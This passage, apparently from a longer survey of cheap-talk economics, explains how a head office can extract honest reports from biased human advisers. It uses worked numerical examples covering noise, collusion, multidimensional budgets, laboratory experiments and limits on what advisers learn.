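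Whether the code still works depends on the kind of error. It works with what Ambrus and Lu call replacement noise, in which an adviser usually sees the exact state but occasionally sees an unrelated number. Each adviser strictly prefers the correct message, so a low enough error rate does not change that choice. Ambrus and Lu's proof covers large bounded ranges and any continuous distribution of errors that can produce every number in the range. For an unbounded range, extreme states must also be sufficiently rare, as they are under a normal distribution.

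An error can cause a large loss, because mismatched numbers may lead the decision maker to any action. By a rough calculation for b = 0.05, if each adviser sees a random number 1 per cent of the time, the loss is about 0.0033 with the code and 0.0042 under full delegation. At 2 per cent, delegation does better, because it exposes the decision maker to only one adviser's mistakes.

Continuous noise, in which each adviser's observation is always slightly off, causes more trouble. An adviser who sees a figure near the edge of a cell cannot be sure which cell the other adviser will describe, and may distort their report to make a mismatch less damaging. The other adviser then has to adjust too, and the whole code can break down. Ambrus and Lu do not know in general how much information one round of direct reports can convey in this case. They cite Lu (2011), who found that, in related settings,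 no equilibrium close to full revelation is robust to arbitrary small noise.

They offer two solutions. In one, both advisers report privately to a neutral mediator, who passes the reports on to head office if they are close enough that both could be honest. Otherwise the mediator sends a fabricated pair of reports centred on a random number, drawn from a distribution that makes the advisers' expected loss infinite. Any lie risks producing an incompatible pair, so both advisers tell the truth and head office learns both observations, even if the noise is large. This solution requires an unbounded range, and the set of observations that one adviser considers possible for the other must shift whenever their own observation changes.

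The other solution uses two rounds of public talk. In the first, one adviser announces cell boundaries that place everything the other adviser might have seen within a single cell. In the second, both advisers report their halves of the code. The decision maker learns the first adviser's observation exactly, and the method also works on large bounded ranges. It requires tighter conditions on the noise. Given what the first adviser has seen, the second adviser's observation must fall within a limited interval, no part of which is too unlikely, and both ends of the interval must rise steadily with the first adviser's observation.

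Getting honest reports would be much simpler if the decision maker could make binding promises. Ambrus and Lu describe a scheme by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2009) in which the decision maker promises to choose at random between the two ends of the range whenever the reports differ. In the uniform example with a fair coin, each adviser's expected loss from disagreement would be at least 0.25, compared with b² when both tell the truth. Advisers with biases below 0.5 therefore report honestly, and still do so if replacement errors are rare enough. With binding promises and two advisers, the decision maker can do better than by delegating to one of them.

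### Collusion

The lower-report rule assumes that the advisers cannot coordinate. Suppose the manager and the sales director both have a bias of 0.1 and meet beforehand. They can agree to add 10 million to the right size. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, because a lower report would shrink the plant and a higher one would have no effect. Battaglini uses this example to show that collusion can defeat the rule.

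A head office that doesn't suspect collusion builds 10 million too much every time and loses 0.0100, the same as under full delegation. If it suspects collusion, it will discount the reports. The two advisers are then equivalent to a single adviser with a bias of 0.1, and the loss rises to 0.0308. Two advisers with the same bias could also defeat the code of Ambrus and Lu, since together they can name any cell. Advisers with opposite biases find it harder to collude, because any move away from the truth hurts one of them.

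Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, looked for the simplest arrangements that resist collusion. In his model, the decision maker chooses between two actions, and a bigger lie uses up more of an adviser's resources. For instance, a manager who has staff fabricate figures has fewer staff left for other work. Vaccari calls an arrangement efficient if the decision maker always chooses correctly and nobody uses up resources on lying.

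Consulting one adviser is never efficient. Consulting two advisers with the same bias can be efficient if they report simultaneously and the decision maker rejects the action they favour whenever they disagree, but the advisers can defeat this by agreeing on a lie. Having them speak in turn does not solve the problem. When two advisers with opposed biases report simultaneously, some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. Hearing two opposed advisers publicly, one after the other, is the only simple arrangement that is both efficient and safe from collusion.

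Suppose head office should approve a project if its value is above zero. The sales director, who speaks first, wants it approved, and the finance director wants it rejected. The finance director gains 5 from blocking a project that only breaks even and at most 5 from blocking a better one. A director who misstates the value loses 1 for each unit of error. If the sales director reports a negative value, head office rejects the project. If the sales director reports a positive value, head office approves the project unless the finance director reports −5 or lower.

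When the true value is 2, a report of −5 would cost the finance director 7, which is more than blocking the project is worth. When the true value is −2 and the sales director claims it is 1, the same report would cost only 3, so the finance director would send it and block the project. The sales director therefore gains nothing by lying, so both tell the truth and the finance director never has to report −5. Vaccari compares this to the burden of proof in a trial.

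The result depends on advisers losing something when they lie. If they lose nothing, no arrangement is efficient in Vaccari's model, because the finance director could report −5 whatever the true value. It also matters that the decision maker has only two actions to choose from. With a continuous range of actions, private reports from opposed advisers can also be efficient and collusion-proof, but only if the decision maker can commit to an extreme action when the reports differ.

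### When a second opinion does harm

A second adviser can also make the first less honest. Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Asking One Too Many?*, studied advisers who each have one imperfect piece of evidence. Head office chooses between building and not building, which are equally likely to be right. In a numerical example of their model, each adviser's evidence points to the right action 80 per cent of the time. Choosing the right action is worth 1 to everybody. The advisers get a further 0.2 if head office builds, and head office gets a further 0.2 if it doesn't.

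If head office always follows the first opinion, the adviser reports honestly. An adviser with evidence against building expects 0.8 from reporting it, but only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 from recommending that head office build.

Now suppose that head office asks a second, honest adviser whenever the first recommends building, and builds only if both agree. If the first adviser has evidence against building but recommends it anyway, the second will usually have similar evidence and stop the project. The lie changes the decision only if the second adviser's evidence favours building. The two pieces of evidence then cancel out, and building is as likely to be right as not. Approval therefore doesn't make a wrong decision more likely, and the first adviser gains 0.2 from it. Lying raises the adviser's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.864. Ishida and Shimizu show that the first adviser will lie here however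 small the bias.

Head office may still be unable to resist asking the second adviser. If it believed an honest first adviser's recommendation to build, it would want further evidence, because that evidence might justify the decision it prefers. In the main version of the model, head office may also find the second piece of evidence on its own. If the chance of this is 90 per cent, it will wait whenever the delay costs less than 0.0576. In the only informative equilibrium, the first adviser then always recommends building, and head office decides on the second piece of evidence alone. It has one useful piece of evidence, as it would have had by following an honest first adviser without waiting, but it also bears the cost of the delay. If head office is less likely to find the evidence itself, there is another equilibrium in which the first adviser is honest and the second is not, and waiting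 can be worthwhile.

When seeking a second opinion does harm, head office would gain by making one impossible or expensive to obtain. Ishida and Shimizu suggest setting a deadline that leaves time to consult only one adviser.

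## Two advisers on a question with several dimensions

When the answer to a question is a single number, two advisers will not keep reporting it exactly if mistakes are possible. But Battaglini found that when a decision has two or more dimensions, two biased advisers can reveal everything, however large their biases, unless the biases lie along the same line.

Suppose head office has to set two budgets, one for a plant and one for a laboratory. The production manager wants to spend 3 million more on the plant and 1 million more on the laboratory than head office would, a bias of (3, 1). The research director wants to spend 1 million less on the plant and 4 million more on the laboratory, a bias of (−1, 4). Each party's loss is the sum of the squared differences between the chosen budgets and the ones they want. Head office's loss would therefore be 3² + 1² = 10 if it delegated to the manager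 and (−1)² + 4² = 17 if it delegated to the director.

### Asking each adviser for one number

Each pair of budgets can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the plant budget measured across and the laboratory budget measured upwards. The manager's ideal point lies 3 across and 1 up from the right point, and this gap is the manager's bias. A line drawn through the right point, perpendicular to the bias, has no point closer to the manager's ideal than the right point itself. A manager who could choose only from this line would therefore choose the right point.

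Head office does not know the right point, so it relies on the director to tell it where this line is. The manager tells it where a second line is, at right angles to the director's bias. The right budgets are where the two lines cross.

The direction (−1, 3) is at right angles to the manager's bias, because −1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 0. Similarly, (4, 1) is at right angles to the director's. Let p be the right budget for the plant and q the right budget for the laboratory. Head office asks the director for the number d = 3p + q, which stays the same along any line in the direction (−1, 3). It asks the manager for m = −p + 4q, which stays the same along any line in the direction (4, 1). It then solves the two equations:

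plant = (4d − m)/13, laboratory = (d + 3m)/13.

If the right budgets are 50 and 20 million, the manager reports 30 and the director reports 170, and the formulas recover 50 and 20. The table shows what happens if one lies while the other is honest.

| Reports | Plant | Laboratory | Liar's loss if honest | Liar's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager adds 13 | 49 | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| Manager subtracts 13 | 51 | 17 | 10 | 20 |
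| Director adds 13 | 54 | 21 | 17 | 34 |
| Director subtracts 13 | 46 | 19 | 17 | 34 |

The manager's lies move the budgets only in the direction (−1, 3), and the director's only in the direction (4, 1). A lie of size x adds 10(x/13)² to the manager's loss if the manager tells it, or 17(x/13)² to the director's if the director does, so even a small lie hurts the adviser who tells it. These amounts would be the same if both biases were ten times larger. Head office's loss from delegating to the manager would then rise from 10 to 1,000, but its loss from consulting both advisers would still be zero.

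Each adviser can name both budgets without doing any algebra, as long as head office uses only the relevant combination of the two figures. The construction also extends to more than two dimensions.

Battaglini applied the result to a puzzle about legislatures. Earlier theories predicted that a legislature would want committees with views close to its own, because more biased advisers reveal less. But he cites the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, who found a statistically significant ideological bias in a third of the committees he examined in the United States Congress. If the issues have several dimensions, committees with extreme views can still be good sources, provided their biases point in different directions.

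### Mistakes, collusion and the order of speaking

Any two reported numbers correspond to exactly one pair of budgets, so the reports cannot contradict each other, as with the two-part code for a single question. Each adviser also strictly prefers to be honest, so Battaglini's equilibrium still holds if each adviser occasionally observes an unrelated state by mistake.

The scheme also resists collusion. Both advisers would prefer budgets of 51 and 22 million to the right ones, because the manager's loss would fall from 10 to 5 and the director's from 17 to 8. To get these budgets, the manager would have to report 37 and the director 175. But if the director reports 175, the manager does better to report 30.5. The budgets are then 51.5 and 20.5 million, which reduces the manager's loss to 2.5 but raises the director's to 18.5, more than the 17 under honest reporting. Battaglini proved that,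 with squared losses, honesty is the only pair of strategies from which neither adviser would want to depart alone. The advisers could still defeat the scheme if they could enforce their agreement.

Battaglini's construction can fail if one adviser hears the other's report before speaking. A manager who speaks first can report 31 instead of 30, knowing that the director will adjust the second report slightly in response. The budgets become 49.94 and 20.24 million, and the manager's loss falls from 10 to 9.94. Battaglini showed that speaking in turn does no harm if the two biases are at right angles. The biases in this example are nearly at right angles, so the manager gains little.

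Head office and both advisers must know the directions of the biases, because these determine which numbers to ask for. Suppose head office believes the manager's bias is (3, 1) when it is (3, 2), and the director reports honestly. The manager can then gain by moving the budgets to 49.7 and 20.9 million, which gives head office a loss of 0.9, compared with 13 if it delegated to this manager. For a given error in the direction, the loss grows with the square of the bias, so the size of the bias matters when head office is unsure of its direction.

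### Parallel biases

Suppose the director's bias were (6, 2), twice the manager's. The lines at right angles to the two biases would both run in the direction (−1, 3), so they would not cross at a single point. Head office would still need somebody to report 3p + q honestly, but both advisers would want to exaggerate it. If the biases were instead (3, 1) and (−3, −1), one adviser would want to exaggerate it and the other to understate it. In both cases the advisers disagree with head office along the same line, so head office faces the same difficulties as with a one-dimensional question.

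Full revelation may still be possible by other means. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) show in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* that it is always possible when both biases point in the same direction. Head office can then apply the lower-report rule along that direction, though the rule has the same weaknesses as on a single question.

In theory, Battaglini's construction needs only the slightest difference in direction between the two biases, but nearly parallel biases make it very sensitive to errors. With biases of (3, 1) and (3, 1.1), the two lines cross at an angle of less than 2 degrees. If a mistaken report shifts one line sideways by 1 million, the crossing point moves by about 34 million. With the original biases, which are almost at right angles, the same shift moves it by about 1 million.

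### When some pairs of reports are impossible

The construction assumes that the budgets can be any numbers, including negative ones. Suppose the company needs no plant and the right budget for the laboratory is 20 million. Honest reports would be m = 80 and d = 20. If the manager adds 4.3 to their number, the formulas give a plant budget of about −0.3 million and a laboratory budget of 21 million. Head office cannot spend a negative amount, so it might set the plant budget to zero and leave the laboratory budget at 21 million. The manager's loss would then fall from 10 to 9, so the manager would gain by lying.

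Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the same problem with a policymaker who divides a fixed sum between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser is biased towards education and the other towards the military. If either lies, their two reports can together imply more spending on education and the military than the budget allows. As on a single question, the policymaker then needs a response that would deter either adviser from lying.

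They worked out when such a response exists. Suppose both advisers report the full state, and their reports differ. Head office needs an action that the manager would not prefer to the right one if the director's report is correct, and that the director would not prefer to the right one if the manager's report is correct. On the map, the actions an adviser prefers to the right one lie inside a circle centred on the adviser's ideal point and passing through the right point. Full revelation is possible if and only if, for every pair of conflicting reports, some possible action lies inside neither circle.

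The table applies this condition to different sets of possible budgets. The length of a bias is the distance from the right point to the adviser's ideal, which is about 3.2 million for the manager and 4.1 million for the director.

| Possible budgets | Condition | For biases (3, 1) and (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A disc | Possible only if neither bias is longer than the radius, or both point in the same direction | Possible if the radius is at least 4.1 million |
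| A square | Always possible if the advisers do not pull in opposite directions on either budget; otherwise impossible if one adviser's bias exceeds half the side on both budgets | Impossible if the side is below 2 million |
| Any shape | Possible if the two lengths add up to no more than half the greatest distance across | Possible if that distance is at least 14.6 million |

Full revelation would therefore be possible with these two advisers if each budget could be anywhere from 0 to 100 million, but not if head office already knew each budget to within 1 million. In the second case, head office would have little need for advice.

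For very large biases, Ambrus and Takahashi found that full revelation requires a single possible action that is at least as bad as any other for both advisers. If both advisers want larger budgets for the plant and the laboratory, head office can threaten to set both budgets at zero. With biases in the directions of the example, the manager's worst outcome is zero for both budgets, but the director's is 100 million for the plant and nothing for the laboratory. No single threat works against both, so full revelation fails if their biases are large enough, even with further rounds of talk.

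The same rule explains the results for one dimension, where advisers biased in the same direction share a worst outcome and those biased in opposite directions do not. Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that the limits on the state matter more than the number of dimensions.

Head office may also be unsure of the advisers' biases. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) considers this uncertainty when the available policies are limited. It proves that whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one that is robust to this uncertainty.

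### How believable the threats are

Some of these equilibria require strange responses to small disagreements. Suppose the manager reports budgets of 0.1 million for the plant and zero for the laboratory, while the director reports zero for both. Choosing figures at or near either report would reward a manager who had exaggerated the plant budget or a director who had understated it. The closest response that deters both lies is to spend about 3.2 million on the plant and 4.2 million on the laboratory, more than 5 million away from either report.

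Ambrus and Takahashi therefore asked what happens if head office must respond to nearly identical reports with an action close to both, a requirement they call diagonal continuity. On a square of any size, full revelation is then impossible if one adviser wants more of everything and the other wants less of something, as in this example. If the set of possible states is two-dimensional with a smooth boundary, such as a disc, even the smallest biases make full revelation impossible unless they point in exactly the same direction.

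Two advisers can still be useful in these cases. Ambrus and Takahashi showed that, under mild conditions, advisers whose biases are not exactly opposite can always convey some information in an equilibrium that meets this requirement. The amount does not shrink to zero as the biases grow.

### When one dimension gives away another

Half of Battaglini's construction often fails when the decision maker has only one adviser. Even though the manager agrees with head office along the direction (−1, 3), they may not report the right position along it. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that this happens because information about one dimension usually changes what the decision maker believes about the others.

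Suppose that projects needing a large laboratory relative to the plant also tend to be expensive overall. For every million by which the manager's report moves head office in the direction (−1, 3), head office also expects the right budgets to be half a million further in the direction of the manager's bias. The manager can therefore get a more generous budget by exaggerating in the direction where the manager and head office agree. The best exaggeration is about 1.3 million, which reduces the manager's loss from 10 to 8. It would be ten times larger if the bias were ten times larger.

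Levy and Razin's *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"* (2007) extends the result to a broad class of preferences. When the bias is large, a boundary between two messages can exist only if both messages leave the decision maker with almost the same expectation along the direction of conflict. The distribution of the state determines how many such boundaries there are, and if there are none, the adviser can convey almost nothing.

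An early working paper by Levy and Razin, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, made the stronger claim that informative equilibria with very biased advisers depend on exact assumptions and disappear if these change slightly. Ambrus and Takahashi point to a counterexample in *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007). There, under simple conditions, an adviser who knows about several issues can credibly rank them, and this result generally survives small asymmetries between the issues.

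For example, suppose the adviser knows two independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and has the same bias b on both. The adviser says which number is larger, and the decision maker chooses 2/3 for that one and 1/3 for the other. The adviser cannot exaggerate both numbers in a ranking, so the report is honest however large b is. The combined loss is 1/9, or 0.1111, compared with 0.1667 without information. At b = 0.4, one-shot advice on each number separately conveys nothing. The ranking then does better even than delegating each decision with its own ceiling, which has a combined loss of 0.1493. At b = 0.2, separate ceilings do far better than the ranking, with a combined loss of 0.0587.

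Battaglini's construction still works when the dimensions are correlated, provided both advisers know the state exactly. Levy and Razin explain in their working paper that the director's report already tells head office the position along the manager's direction of conflict, so the manager's report cannot change head office's beliefs about it. But if the advisers observe the state imperfectly, the director's report leaves some uncertainty, and the manager's report may again influence head office in the direction of conflict. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, say Levy and Razin showed that full revelation is not robust under a different information structure from Battaglini's. Levy and Razin's published article includes a model with several advisers and noisy signals.

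Battaglini's result is most secure when both advisers know the state exactly, their biases point in clearly different directions, everybody knows those directions, and the range of possible states is unlimited.

### Experiments with two advisers

Lai and colleagues tested a simplified version of the construction in the laboratory. The state had a horizontal part, left or right, and a vertical part, up or down, with all four combinations equally likely. Two advisers saw the state and simultaneously recommended actions to a decision maker, who then chose one of four. In the main game, one adviser should reveal the horizontal part and the other the vertical part. The table gives the payoffs when the state is left and up.

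| Action | Horizontal adviser | Vertical adviser | Decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Each adviser prefers an action other than the one that is best for the decision maker. But if the vertical adviser honestly says "up", the horizontal adviser can only choose between 20 for saying "left" and 0 for saying "right". Likewise, if the horizontal adviser honestly says "left", the vertical adviser gets 20 for "up" and 0 for "down". In theory, the decision maker should therefore always find the right action with both advisers, but only half the time with the horizontal adviser alone.

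In some states, whether an adviser should be honest depends on how likely they think the other adviser is to be honest. When the state is right and up, a vertical adviser who says "up" gets 20 if the other adviser is honest and 15 if not. Saying "down" yields 0 if the other is honest and 60 if not. Honesty is therefore best only if the vertical adviser thinks the other is at least 9/13 (about 69 per cent) likely to be honest. Lai and colleagues also designed a game in which each adviser does best to be honest about their own part of the state whatever the other does.

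Participants in that second game followed the theory closely. Advisers were honest about their own part of the state and chose at random on the other. Decision makers followed each recommendation only where it was reliable. Behaviour was further from the theory in games where an adviser's honesty depended on the other adviser. Even so, decision makers generally identified the state more often with two advisers than with one.

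Lai and colleagues got much better results when they let the horizontal adviser send only "left" or "right" and the vertical adviser only "up" or "down". Decision makers then followed the recommendations almost every time, and advisers were honest significantly more often. The improvement was most notable in the games where advisers had strayed furthest from the theory before the restriction. This suggests that a decision maker should ask each adviser only for the one number the construction needs, even though letting them say more is harmless in theory.

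Another version tested Ambrus and Takahashi's point about impossible reports. Lai and colleagues removed the state "right, down", so a decision maker who received "right" from one adviser and "down" from the other knew that at least one message was false. Full revelation requires the decision maker to respond with "left, up" at least four times out of five, although this contradicts both messages. A decision maker who thinks that one adviser is honest, and that it is equally likely to be either, would expect a payoff of 20 from that response but 25 from "right, up" or "left, down". If the decision maker chose between those two at random, a vertical adviser in the state "right, up" would expect 40 from lying and only 20 from honesty. In the experiment, decision makers responded in ways that could not support full revelation, and advisers followed the theory less often than in the version with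 four states.

Vespa and Wilson ran a separate experiment with a larger set of states, represented as positions on circles. This avoided impossible pairs of reports. Lai and colleagues summarise the results as showing that full revelation could occur, but partial revelation was the norm. Advisers exaggerated, and decision makers used various rules of thumb to interpret their reports. Vespa and Wilson suggest that participants may have reasoned only a few steps ahead about what the others would do.

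## Limiting what the adviser learns

A decision maker can also change what the adviser knows before asking for advice. Head office, for example, may control which market studies the manager can commission, or how detailed the manager's sales data are. *Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) covers the case where the decision maker can make the adviser's information less precise without seeing that information. Ivanov found that this reverses Dessein's ranking. If the two parties' interests are not too far apart, the decision maker does better with advice from a partly informed adviser than with full delegation to a perfectly informed one.

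### Dividing the range in advance

In the simplest version, the adviser learns only which of n equal intervals contains the state. If the adviser reports this truthfully, the decision maker chooses the midpoint of the interval.

An adviser who knows that the state lies in an interval with midpoint m would like the action m + b. Telling the truth brings the action m, which misses by b. Claiming the next interval up brings m + 1/n, which misses by 1/n − b. The truth is at least as good if b is no larger than 1/n − b, which means that

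b ≤ 1/(2n).

Larger exaggerations overshoot the adviser's preferred action by more, and understatement moves the action away from it. The decision maker's loss is the variance within one interval, 1/(12n²).

With b = 0.1, the condition allows five intervals. The manager learns only which band of 20 million contains the right size, and head office builds for 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 million. The loss is 1/300, or 0.0033, compared with 0.0100 under full delegation. With b = 0.2, the condition allows two intervals and the loss is 1/48, or 0.0208, compared with 0.0400.

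When 1/(2b) is a whole number, as it is at b = 0.1, the loss is exactly a third of the loss from full delegation. The intervals are then 2b wide, so the action differs from the state by at most b, and usually by less, whereas under full delegation it always differs by b.

### Why knowing less makes the adviser more useful

A fully informed manager would not always keep to this code. If the right size were 19 million, the manager would want 29 million and would claim the band from 20 to 40 million, because head office would then build for 30 million instead of 10. If the right size were 1 million, the manager would be happy with a plant of 10 million. A manager who knows only that the right size is below 20 million cannot tell these cases apart. Exaggerating brings no gain on average, because it would help in the first case but hurt in the second.

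As in the earlier example with four possible states, gaps between reports keep the adviser honest, but here the decision maker creates them. Some information is lost because the adviser never learns it, but a fully informed adviser would withhold much more.

The manager gains too, because their expected loss is still head office's loss plus b². At b = 0.1, it falls from 0.0408 under one-shot advice to 0.0133. Both parties would therefore agree beforehand that the manager should know less. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a study of government leaders and their expert advisers, similarly finds that a leader sometimes prefers an adviser of limited competence, because the leader faces a trade-off between more frequent and more informative advice.

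The intervals do not have to be equal. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015) gives the general condition that the widths of any two neighbouring intervals add up to at least 4b. With b = 0.2, widths of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 satisfy this condition and reduce the loss from 0.0208 to 0.0193. The table uses the best widths for each bias.

| Bias b | Intervals | Advice with limited information | Best mediator, fully informed adviser | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
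|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0193 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Up to a bias of b = 1/4, limiting what the adviser learns does better than capped delegation. No way of talking to a single, fully informed adviser can do that. Above 1/4, limiting the adviser's information suddenly stops working, because the intervals are too narrow even when the whole range is split into only two. A mediator can still get some information from a fully informed adviser at these biases.

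The head office also does not need to promise to stop asking. At b = 0.1, once it has learned the right band, it would gain nothing by letting the manager study the matter further and report again. The bias is then half the width of the remaining range, and at that ratio even a mediator could extract no more information.

### Tests in sequence

The decision maker can do better still by letting the adviser learn in stages. In Ivanov's 2015 paper, the adviser runs a series of yes-or-no tests, each showing whether the state is above a cutoff. The cutoffs are fixed in advance and go down from one test to the next. The adviser reports each result before running the next test, and the decision maker acts on the first report that the state is above the cutoff.

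Suppose b = 0.1 and the cutoffs are 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 20 million. If the first test shows that the right size is above 90 million, the manager wants about 105 million. Head office will never build more than 95 million, and the manager gets this by telling the truth.

If the right size is below 90 million, it averages 45 million, and the manager wants 55 million on average. If the manager claimed that it was above 90 million, the plant would be fixed at 95 million and all later tests would be useless. The manager therefore tells the truth and goes on to the next test.

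Suppose the test shows that the right size is above 80 million. The manager now knows that it is between 80 and 90 million and would like to build for 95 million. But the manager has already reported that it is below 90 million, so the largest plant still available is 85 million, and the manager can get it by reporting the test result truthfully.

A manager who learned all the results at once would claim to be in the band above. Learning in stages prevents this because the higher actions are no longer available by the time the manager knows enough to want them.

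The method stops working for low states. A manager who knows only that the state is below 4b expects it to be 2b and wants 3b, which is halfway between 2b and 4b. Below 4b, very fine tests would tempt the manager to exaggerate, so the best schedule has only one more test, at 2b. In the example, the last two cutoffs are 40 and 20 million.

The seven tests give a loss of 0.0018. Adding more tests above 40 million reduces it towards 4b³/3, or 0.0013, which is the loss from the two lowest intervals alone. A few tests can come close to this limit. In Ivanov's example, with b = 3/14, two tests reduce the loss from 1/48 to about 1/75, and no number of tests can reduce it below about 1/76.

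For small biases, the loss with a single report is about b²/3, so staged tests reduce it by a factor of about 1/(4b). This factor is 2.5 at b = 0.1 and 25 at b = 0.01. Staged tests also reveal the high states almost exactly, whereas a single report is most precise about the low ones.

Ivanov suggests weapons procurement as an application. Suppose a weapon's value depends on the highest temperature at which it works, and the military wants Congress to spend more on it than Congress would like. Congress could require field tests at a series of falling temperatures, with each result reported before the next test. If the military could run all the tests before reporting any results, it would have the same reason to exaggerate as the manager who learns everything at once.

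Congress would not have to commit to the schedule. Ivanov shows that the decision maker has no reason to depart from it, because the adviser can respond by sending uninformative messages from then on. The benefit depends on which states are likely. At b = 3/14, the tests convey nothing if likelihood rises steadily across the range of states, starting from zero at the bottom. If tests are costly, a single study with several cutoffs may be better than a long series.

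Ivanov cites his 2013 paper, in which a decision maker can learn the state exactly by choosing each new test based on the adviser's earlier reports. That method requires much finer control over the adviser's information, and it can fail if the adviser starts with even a little private knowledge.

### Keeping the source of the information secret

In the arrangements so far, the adviser knows how their information was produced. In *Information Design and Strategic Communication*, Krähmer (2021) lets the decision maker choose at random how it is produced and keep the choice secret. The decision maker can then check whether the adviser's report is consistent with that choice, but the adviser can't tell beforehand whether a lie would pass the check. Krähmer shows that the decision maker can do virtually as well as with complete information, even if the conflict of interest is large.

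Blinded data analysis keeps an analyst honest by withholding information from them. An analyst who wants a drug to be approved compares two groups of patients, labelled A and B, without knowing which group received it. Falsely reporting that group A did better is as likely to harm the drug's chances of approval as to help them.

A simple cipher, separate from Krähmer's proof, extends this to the uniform example. Suppose a machine picks a secret number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 million, and adds it to the right size of the plant. If the total is over 100 million, the machine subtracts 100 million. The manager sees only this coded figure and learns nothing from it about the right size. Head office knows the secret number but does not see the coded figure until the manager reports it.

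If the manager reports honestly, head office decodes the right size exactly. Suppose b = 0.1 and the manager instead adds 10 million to the coded figure. Nine times out of ten, head office builds exactly what the manager wants. But if the right size is 95 million, the report decodes to 5 million, 100 million less than the manager wants. Without the subtraction it would decode to 105 million, which is outside the range, so head office would know the report was false. The manager's expected loss from adding the 10 million is 0.1 × 1² = 0.10, compared with 0.01 from reporting honestly.

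More generally, a manager who adds d to the coded figure has an expected loss of

b² + d(1 − d).

Honesty is therefore strictly best however large the bias, and head office's loss is zero. This depends on the manager having no other information. A manager who knows that the right size is below 90 million can safely add 10 million to the coded figure and get exactly the plant they want.

The adviser must also be able to do the work without knowing what the coded data mean. A statistician can compare two groups without knowing what the labels mean, but a manager can hardly plan a factory without learning roughly how large it should be. Delegation would not help either, since a manager who knows nothing about the right size would build for 60 million every time. At b = 0.1 this gives a loss of 0.0933, worse than deciding without any information.

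### Combining limited information with delegation

Ivanov's 2010 paper found that informational control and delegation can be substitutes or complements, depending on whether the decision maker can restrict the actions open to the adviser.

Limiting the adviser's information is harmful under full delegation. An adviser who knows only which of n equal intervals contains the state chooses that interval's midpoint plus b, so the loss is b² + 1/(12n²), compared with b² for a fully informed adviser. The decision maker should therefore limit the adviser's information or delegate fully, but not both.

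Limiting what the adviser learns and restricting the adviser's choices work better together. Lou (2021), in *Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation*, found the best combination for the uniform example. In this combination, the adviser learns only which interval contains the state and then chooses from a short list of permitted actions.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the manager learns only which of six equal bands contains the right size. Head office permits plants of 10, 26.7, 43.3, 60, 76.7 and 93.3 million, each 1.7 million above the middle of its band. A manager who knows the right size is in the lowest band expects it to be 8.3 million and wants 18.3 million, which is halfway between the two smallest permitted plants. The manager is therefore willing to choose the smaller one.

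Advice alone could support only five bands. Head office can make the manager willing to distinguish six by permitting slightly larger plants than it would choose itself. The loss is then 0.0026, of which 0.0023 comes from the width of the bands and 0.0003 from the excess size. The best arrangement has seven bands of slightly unequal width and a loss of 0.0025.

Lou found that under the best combination, the adviser picks the same action from the list as the decision maker would with the same information. The decision maker would therefore not choose a different item from the list, but would still like to choose an action outside it. In the example, head office would rather build for 8.3 million than for 10 million in the lowest band. The decision maker must still promise not to interfere, but is less tempted to break that promise than under ordinary delegation.

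| Bias b | Single report, limited information | Staged tests, lower limit | Capped delegation, full information | Permitted list, limited information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.0023 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.0193 | 0.0107 | 0.0293 | 0.0102 |
| 0.25 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 | 0.0417 | 0.0152 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0540 | 0.0233 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0747 | 0.0433 |

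The combination helps most when the bias is too large for advice to work. At b = 0.4, head office can tell the manager only whether the right size is above or below 50 million, and permit plants of 40 and 90 million. This nearly halves head office's loss compared with capped delegation. It also reduces the manager's expected loss from 0.1707 to 0.0833, because the manager can build a plant of 90 million, while capped delegation allows at most 60 million.

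### Whether the decision maker can control what the adviser knows

Lou gives several reasons why a decision maker who can control the information may be unable to look at it herself and do without the adviser. Senior managers may have authority over access to data but no time to process them. A regulator may have no data on consumers but can prohibit a monopolist from using certain data to set prices. The monopolist may still have those data, as long as its prices do not depend on them.

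How the decision maker limits the adviser's information also matters. *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov, 2011) considers an adviser who learns from a number of trials, each of which succeeds with a probability equal to the state. The decision maker can limit the adviser's information only by allowing fewer trials. With b = 0.1, the adviser will report the number of successes honestly if there are no more than three trials. But even honest reports of three trials leave a loss of 1/30, or 0.0333, which is more than the loss of 0.0308 from a fully informed adviser's one-shot advice. Argenziano and colleagues calculated results for up to 3,000 trials and found that, for a large set of biases, a fully informed adviser was better than one limited to any number of trials.

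Ivanov's intervals are more useful because they leave out only fine detail. The adviser knows for certain which part of the range contains the state, while a few trials leave them unsure even of that. A decision maker who can only give the adviser less time or a smaller budget may therefore gain nothing. (Advisers who choose for themselves how much to learn are a separate case, in which, as Pei (2015) shows in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, an adviser who pays for information passes all of it on.)

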